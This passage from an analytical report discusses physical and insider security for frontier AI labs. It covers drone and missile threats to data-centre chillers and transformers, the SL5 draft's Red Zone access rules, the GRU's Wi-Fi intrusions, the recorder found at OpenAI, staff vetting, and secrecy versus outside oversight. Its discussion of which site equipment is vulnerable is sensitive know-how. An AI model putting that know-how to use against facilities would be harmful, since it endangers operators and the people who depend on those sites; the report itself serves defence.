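Operators can do little to stop a drone in flight, so they should concentrate on limiting the damage. Kahn points out that an attacker can disable a site by damaging its chillers, generators or gas turbines, without hitting the server halls.

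Solid walls can protect transformers against gunfire and keep a fire in one from spreading to the next. Chillers are harder to enclose because they need a large flow of air, but steel mesh can keep a small drone from landing on them. Mesh would do little against a military drone with a large warhead.

Spacing equipment apart helps against both. Suppose a site has ten chillers and needs eight. If all ten stand in one row, a single explosion might destroy four and leave the site short of cooling. If they stand in five separate pairs, losing one pair still leaves eight. The operator pays for longer pipes and more land, but not for more chillers. Storing spare transformers away from the working ones follows the same principle.

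The UAE is considering underground data centers, according to Tom's Hardware. Burying the servers would protect the most expensive equipment, but a 300-megawatt site would still have to release about 300 megawatts of heat at the surface. An attack on the cooling equipment there would stop the site but leave the accelerators intact.

### Zones and access rules in the SL5 draft

The draft SL5 standard adapts American rules for rooms that hold highly classified intelligence. A facility has shielded Red Zones and can also have Black Zones, which have no network path to the protected models. The draft calls for several layers of security around each Red Zone, such as a fence and controlled areas inside the building, so that guards can detect intruders before they reach it.

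Every Red Zone entrance and exit has an access control vestibule, a small chamber between two doors that can't both be open at once. Sensors check that only one person has entered, and that person must prove their identity in more than one way. This stops people from entering with a borrowed badge or following a colleague through the door.

Only people with the draft's highest clearance may enter without an escort, and two of them must be present at all times. A corrupt employee would therefore need an accomplice. If 1% of cleared staff were corrupt and the operator paired them at random, about one pair in 10,000 would consist of two corrupt people. The protection is much weaker if employees can choose their own partners.

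The rule takes a lot of staff time. At a site where technicians spend eight hours a day replacing transceivers, two cleared employees would spend a combined 16 hours a day watching the work.

Sensors must cover every entry point and detect motion inside. The draft then sets two limits on how quickly guards must respond to an alarm:

- 5 minutes for open storage, where protected material is accessible outside a container;
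- 15 minutes for closed storage, where staff lock the material in government-approved containers when nobody is there.

A running data hall seems closer to open storage, because the weights are in working machines rather than in a safe. Local police would struggle to meet the five-minute limit, so most sites would need their own guards. Keeping six guards on duty around the clock takes about 30 employees. At $100,000 each, they would cost $3 million a year, the same as losing 7.5 hours of computing at the 200,000-accelerator site.

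The limits on guard response time have no matching requirement for how long the doors and walls must hold. If an intruder can do the damage in three minutes, a five-minute response meets the standard but fails to stop the attack. Operators should time both the simulated attack and the guards' response in unannounced drills, and plan around the slowest response.

A larger gap is that the access rules currently protect the secrecy of the weights much better than the site's ability to keep running. Transformers and chillers have no network path to the models, so they can legally be placed outside the Red Zones, where these alarm limits don't apply. Thiergart and colleagues list the isolation of shared power, cooling and fire suppression as an open question. They also question whether a company's own security chief can credibly certify its site.

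### Hardening one site or spreading the work

Suppose a company can build one large data center or three smaller ones, and each site has a 2% chance of being knocked out in a given year. With one site, the company has a 2% chance of losing all its capacity. With three, it has a 5.9% chance of losing at least a third of its capacity, but only about one chance in 125,000 of losing it all. The average loss is the same in both cases.

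This calculation holds only if the attacks are independent, and the attacks in the Gulf were not. Cloud companies divide each region into availability zones, separate data centers that can take over from one another after a fire or power failure. Iran's strikes disabled two of the three zones in the UAE at once, so the usual backup arrangements failed, according to TeleGeography's *War in the Middle East, Damaged Data Centers, and Cloud Disruptions*. Backup sites have to be far enough apart that they can't all be hit in the same war.

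Most of Amazon's customers resumed work in other regions by using backups or copying data that was still accessible. Moving a frontier training run is harder because few other sites have enough free accelerators. The SL5 draft also keeps each group of machines with direct access to the weights inside a single building. Large data transfers between buildings must use encrypted physical media, and Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that this may make training across several sites infeasible.

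A sensible compromise is to train at one well-protected site and regularly send an encrypted copy of the model to a distant site. If a courier takes a copy every day, an attack destroys about a day of progress, or two days if it also destroys a copy waiting to leave. The company would still need somewhere to continue the training run. The extra copy gives thieves another target, but it is small enough to protect in a vault instead of a data center.

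Serving users is easier to spread across sites, since each site can run its own copy of a finished model. For this work, several ordinary sites are probably a better investment than one heavily fortified one, provided that each can protect the model's weights.

### Deterrence and defense against a foreign military

Gladstone doesn't think any data center can be impenetrable. It wants security good enough that the US can identify whoever disables a major AI site, so that the threat of retaliation is credible. This means keeping camera footage and sensor records where an attack can't destroy them.

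This approach is most promising against secret sabotage in peacetime, when a state wants to avoid blame. It did not protect Amazon's sites from Iran's strikes in March. Iran openly claimed responsibility, and it had less to fear from being identified because the US was already bombing it. Spares and backups discourage attacks by reducing what the attacker gains, which works even when the attacker doesn't care about retaliation.

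Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, has suggested that building many data centers in the Middle East may require missile defense for them. Private companies can't realistically provide this. The American Security Project estimates that the US needs to spend at least $2 billion more on cyber and physical defenses for data centers by 2030. A single Patriot air-defense battery with its missiles costs roughly $1 billion, so the estimate can't include serious air defense for more than a site or two.

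Governments have good reason to protect sites that their militaries depend on. The Pentagon uses commercial data centers, including those of AWS, and Iranian media gave this as the reason for attacking Bahrain. Military use can make a data center a legitimate target under the laws of war, which exposes its civilian customers to a danger they didn't choose.

The main objection to governments defending data centers is that taxpayers would be paying for a company's decision to build somewhere dangerous. If governments promised to defend every site, companies would have less reason to consider the risk. It would be fairer for companies to provide fences, guards, walls, spares and backups, and for the state to provide air defense, with priority for sites that do essential public work.

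The American Security Project found no legal framework that defines what the US government owes to privately owned American data centers in other countries, or who is liable if an attack disrupts them. This matters for projects such as Stargate UAE, a planned one-gigawatt AI data center in Abu Dhabi that Iran threatened in April. Before installing accelerators at such a site, companies should agree with the US and host governments on who will defend it, because companies will have little bargaining power once the equipment is there.

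## Research laboratories and offices

Most of the people who design frontier models work in city offices, often far from the data centers where the models run. An office has little equipment that is hard to replace, so it is a poor target for sabotage. A spy would be more interested in the ideas, code and login credentials its staff use every day.

Algorithmic secrets are much smaller than model weights. Thiergart (2025), lead author on the SL5 draft, warned in the talk *Security* that such a secret can be "even just a couple lines of code." The bandwidth limits that protect weights in a data center can't stop someone from leaking an idea they heard in a meeting.

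Thiergart also said that some researchers still kept weights on their own laptops and other hardware, though she expected companies to move the weights back into data centers. The radio attacks on desktop GPUs described earlier are also a concern in offices where researchers run models at their desks.

An office is also harder to close off than a data center, which can limit visitors to a few technicians with work orders. Offices receive job candidates, customers, cleaners and caterers, and other companies may rent the floors above and below.

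### Reaching the Wi-Fi from outside

Wi-Fi signals pass through walls, so anyone within range can try to log in. In April 2018, four officers of the GRU, Russia's military intelligence service, tried this against the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague. The Netherlands Ministry of Defence published an unusually full account in *Remarks Minister of Defense, 4 October in The Hague*.

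The officers flew in on diplomatic passports and rented a Citroën. On April 13, they parked it at a hotel next to the OPCW, with its rear facing the OPCW building. The trunk held equipment for breaking into Wi-Fi networks and capturing login details, and a jacket hid the antenna. Dutch intelligence stopped the operation that afternoon, while the equipment was running, and escorted the men out of the country.

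Dutch intelligence had noticed the team two days earlier, during its routine monitoring of foreign agents, and another country's service helped it work out the team's plans. An AI company can't count on this kind of help, and its own guards would have little reason to be suspicious of a rental car in a hotel parking lot. The officers also had train tickets to Switzerland, where they planned another operation, and one of their laptops contained research on a Swiss laboratory that investigates chemical weapons.

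Four years later, hackers linked to the same GRU unit got into an office's Wi-Fi without going near the office. *The Nearest Neighbor Attack* (Koessel, Adair and Lancaster, 2024), written for the security company Volexity, describes the case. The target worked with Ukraine and, according to TechSpot, was in Washington, DC. SC Media's *Neighboring Wi-Fi networks exploited in APT28 attack* explains that the hackers had guessed some of the target's passwords, but a second login step stopped them from using these over the internet.

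SecurityWeek's *Russian Cyberspies Hacked Building Across Street From Target for Wi-Fi Attack* describes hackers who targeted an office Wi-Fi network that required only a password. They needed a computer within range, so they hacked an organization across the street and connected from there. This was safer for them than parking outside, where they could have been arrested.

The attack worked because the organization protected its Wi-Fi less well than its internet logins. A company can fix this by allowing only devices with a company certificate onto the Wi-Fi, so that a guessed password isn't enough to connect. It can also put its most sensitive work on a wired network that the Wi-Fi can't reach. Asking the neighbors to improve their security would be much less reliable, because the company can't check whether they have done it.

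### The recorder at OpenAI

On September 30, 2026, OpenAI staff found an audio recorder plugged into the back of a television in an executive conference room in San Francisco. According to the US Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026), someone had wrapped the recorder in toilet paper and installed it about two days earlier. Its contents were encrypted. Meetings in the room often covered unpublished research, product plans and dealings with the government.

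The FBI arrested Abdulrahman Alfozan, an OpenAI engineer since July 2025, on October 9. Most of the public evidence comes from the criminal complaint, which ABC News' *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* (2026) summarizes:

- Cameras recorded him near the room about six times in September, although he had no authority to use it.
- The room had no camera when the recorder went in. OpenAI added one, which allegedly filmed him entering and checking behind the television.
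- He had used a workplace software tool to ask about building addresses, meeting rooms and calendars.
- He left a bag in another room with his wallet, identification and a second recorder inside.

OpenAI said it had used its own models to help trace the device. The company fired him and said it had no indication that he had improperly accessed model weights, source code or customer data.

Alfozan pleaded not guilty on November 6 to one count of intercepting oral communications, which carries up to five years in prison, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI会议室窃听案* (2026). Prosecutors say he had booked one-way tickets to Saudi Arabia for October 12, and that the Saudi government had originally paid for his wife's and son's tickets. Alfozan's lawyer said that Alfozan's wife left because of a visa problem and planned to return.

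The judge at first kept him in jail as a flight risk. Prosecutors had cited his frequent contact with a member of the Saudi royal family, according to Al-Monitor's *US judge orders Saudi engineer held in OpenAI case* (2026). On November 24, the judge granted him $1 million bail, citing insufficient evidence that he was spying for the Saudi government, as The Jerusalem Post's *Saudi ex-OpenAI engineer granted bail in alleged spying case* reported. Prosecutors objected that their investigation was incomplete. A trial is expected in January, according to Cedar News' *El saudí acusado de grabar reuniones de OpenAI afrontará juicio en enero* (2026).

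If the camera footage is as prosecutors describe, it is fairly strong evidence that Alfozan knew about the recorder. The evidence that he worked for a foreign government is much weaker, and the charge doesn't require prosecutors to prove that he did. The case matters for an AI company whatever the motive, because a cheap device apparently sat in one of its most sensitive rooms for two days.

A recorder that stores sound without transmitting it can escape a search for radio signals, so someone has to look behind the furniture. If a company checks a room every 30 days, a recorder planted at a random time will run for an average of 15 days before anyone finds it. Daily checks reduce this to half a day. At five minutes a room, checking 20 rooms would take one person 100 minutes a day, which is reasonable for a company with secrets worth billions.

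Another weakness of such a recorder is that somebody normally has to come back to collect it. A company that finds one can therefore learn more by leaving it in place and watching the room, provided it moves its real meetings elsewhere.

### What AI companies say they do

AI companies publish much more about protecting weights than about protecting offices. When Anthropic strengthened its security in May 2025, it said two people must approve access to weights and that it was limiting how fast data could leave its systems. Its safety policy also called for visitor logs and office access controls. But Anthropic did not intend these measures to stop a state that specifically targeted the company, for example by recruiting an employee.

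The Financial Times reported in July 2025 that OpenAI had put fingerprint scanners on some rooms, moved some of its technology onto computers with no outside connection, and restricted who could know about sensitive projects. While OpenAI was developing its o1 model, staff could discuss the project in shared offices only with colleagues approved to work on it.

Such compartments limit what one dishonest employee can learn, but they also make hidden recorders more useful, because an employee who can't attend a meeting can still record it. Companies therefore need to search rooms for recorders as well as restrict access to projects. They publish very little about these searches, so it is unclear how often they do them.

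Access controls can also fail when staff help each other get around them. Thiergart's talk mentions a Google engineer who left with more than 500 documents on chip design. Prosecutors alleged that a colleague had scanned the engineer's badge at an American office so that he would appear to be there while he was in China. A jury convicted the engineer, Linwei Ding, in January 2026.

In May 2025, Thiergart estimated that most frontier companies were between SL2 and SL3, with a few starting on parts of SL4. She called this her own estimate, since companies don't disclose their levels. If she was right, most had not yet reached the level RAND considers necessary against insiders.

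### Threats against offices and staff

Some people come to an AI company's office wanting to hurt the people inside. Shortly after 4 a.m. on April 10, 2026, someone threw a Molotov cocktail at the San Francisco home of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, setting a gate on fire. Less than an hour later, police arrested a 20-year-old man who had allegedly threatened to burn down OpenAI's headquarters, according to AP (2026).

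Surveillance video allegedly shows the man hitting the building's glass doors with a chair. Fortune (2026) reports that he told security staff he had come to "burn it down and kill anyone inside," and that police recovered incendiary devices, a jug of kerosene and a document threatening Altman. These allegations come from the complaint against him.

Stronger office doors do not protect a company's staff on public streets or at home. In this case, the gap between the two incidents was long enough for a warning. A company should therefore lock its offices and alert its staff as soon as an executive's home is attacked, even if the attacker seems to have a personal grudge.

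### An SL5 office in San Francisco

The draft by Thiergart and colleagues allows remote offices, for example in San Francisco, so not every researcher would have to move to a data center. However, anyone who connects to the protected network must do so from inside a Red Zone, which means a remote office would need a sealed room with the same guards, alarms and entry chambers as a Red Zone in a data center.

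The draft's near-total ban on windows matters more in a city, where neighbors may be able to see screens and whiteboards. A laser across the street can also detect the slight vibrations that speech causes in window glass.

The walls, floor and ceiling must also meet one of two government soundproofing grades. The lower grade reduces sound by about 45 decibels, so that people outside can't understand even loud speech. The higher grade reduces it by about 50 decibels.

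Because wireless devices are banned, even keyboards and headsets need cables. The network has no connection to the internet, and its link to the data center needs the same paired encryptors as any other link between buildings.

The construction cost is manageable. If 100 researchers each need 150 square feet and the special construction costs an extra $1,000 per square foot, it adds $15 million, about the price of five racks of accelerators. Finding a landlord who will allow the construction may be harder, since the soundproofing and shielding must also separate the room from the tenants above and below.

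The entry rules would probably have kept an unauthorized engineer out of a room like the one at OpenAI. But soundproof walls don't stop a recorder inside the room, and a ban on wireless devices doesn't cover a recorder without a radio. The intelligence rules the draft is based on also restrict personal electronics, and a company should adopt that restriction explicitly. It also has to make executives hold sensitive meetings in the secure room, because the room can't protect what staff say elsewhere, such as in a café.

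The draft sorts staff into five levels of trust, with more vetting and stricter obligations at each stage.

| Level | Main obligations |
|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | Confidentiality agreement and consent to monitoring |
| 3 | Report foreign contacts and accept limits on second jobs |
| 4 | Give notice of travel and accept that two people must approve certain actions |
| 5 | Follow special rules for handling weights and accept limits on later jobs |

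Everyone fills in a background form modeled on the one for US security clearances, and the top two levels also involve interviews with the employee and their references. The company repeats the checks every 18 months at the lowest level and every 13 months at the highest.

The rule that everyone below level 5 needs an escort in a Red Zone suits a data hall with a few visitors but not an office. If 90 of the 100 researchers were at level 4 and each escort could watch ten people, the company would need nine escorts whenever everyone was at work. Otherwise, it would have to raise all 90 to level 5, which is meant for the few people who look after weights. A later version of the draft should let level 4 researchers work unescorted in an office Red Zone if the room has no direct access to the weights.

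### The cost to research and hiring

The isolated network would be a daily nuisance for researchers, who constantly download papers, code and data. The draft requires the company to hold and screen all outside data before it enters the network. Researchers could read papers on an ordinary computer in another room, but they would have to wait for code.

The rules are stricter for work that uses the weights directly, including interpretability research, which studies a model's internal workings and is an important part of AI safety. The draft bans interactive coding for this work and requires someone to test and sign all code before it runs. A researcher who now tries 20 small changes a day could try only two if each approval took half a day. They could group changes into one request, but this works poorly when each result determines the next experiment.

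The draft is more flexible about other parts of the protected network, where it allows unreviewed experiments if they run in confined environments. A company could develop its interpretability tools there on smaller, less sensitive models, then submit only the final versions for use on the protected models.

Hiring may be a bigger problem than speed. Thiergart said that many technical staff at AI companies are not US citizens, that some may be irreplaceable, and that government clearances take too long for the industry. Her figures were informal, but her argument doesn't depend on exact numbers.

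Checking everyone according to their access, as the draft proposes, is fairer and harder to get around than excluding foreign citizens from sensitive work, which some companies may be tempted to do after the OpenAI arrest. Suppose 500 of a company's 1,000 researchers are foreign citizens, and two of those secretly work for another government. Excluding all 500 would remove both spies, along with 498 honest researchers, some of whom might join a competitor abroad. A foreign government could also get around the ban by using an American, as with the land laws.

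### Secure sites or open research

Some people think city offices can't be made safe enough. In *Situational Awareness* (2024), the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner argued that companies close to building superintelligence should have their researchers work in secure rooms like those intelligence agencies use, with extreme vetting, constant monitoring and strict limits on who knows what. His main reason is that a few stolen ideas could wipe out a country's lead. This is a serious argument if rivals can't soon discover the ideas themselves.

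Thiergart shares much of his concern about foreign states but is more doubtful about copying the government. She warned that the extreme compartmentalization typical of secret programs would have "prohibitive productivity costs," and that engineers don't want to move to the desert.

The history of the Manhattan Project gives some support to both of them. The project built the first atomic bombs at an isolated site in Los Alamos, New Mexico, with guards and censored mail, so strict secrecy doesn't make fast research impossible. But the physicists Klaus Fuchs and Theodore Hall passed its secrets to the Soviet Union. The laboratory's director, Robert Oppenheimer, also insisted on regular meetings where scientists could discuss one another's work, even though the project's military head wanted stricter limits on sharing information.

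Others worry that secrecy hides risks from the public. In *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2024), current and former employees of AI companies wrote that confidentiality agreements kept them from raising concerns about risks. Charlotte Stix and colleagues at Apollo Research, a safety organization, warned in *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) that companies could use very capable models internally with little outside oversight. A sealed office could make both problems worse. A safety researcher might never hear about dangerous behavior in another team's project, and a company could cite security as a reason to turn inspectors away.

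A spy wants to know how to build the model, while a regulator mostly needs to know what it can do, how it behaved in tests and what has gone wrong. A company can usually share what the regulator needs without revealing much about how to build the model. When the two overlap, for example because a safety problem comes from the training method itself, an inspector could read the details in the secure room and leave without a copy.

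A reasonable approach is to put only the most valuable methods and credentials in secure rooms, and to let a safety team into all of them. The company should also give staff a named person outside the company, such as an official with a security clearance, to whom they can report dangers without breaking their agreements. It needs to arrange this before it seals the rooms, because an employee who finds a problem may otherwise have to choose between staying silent and leaking.
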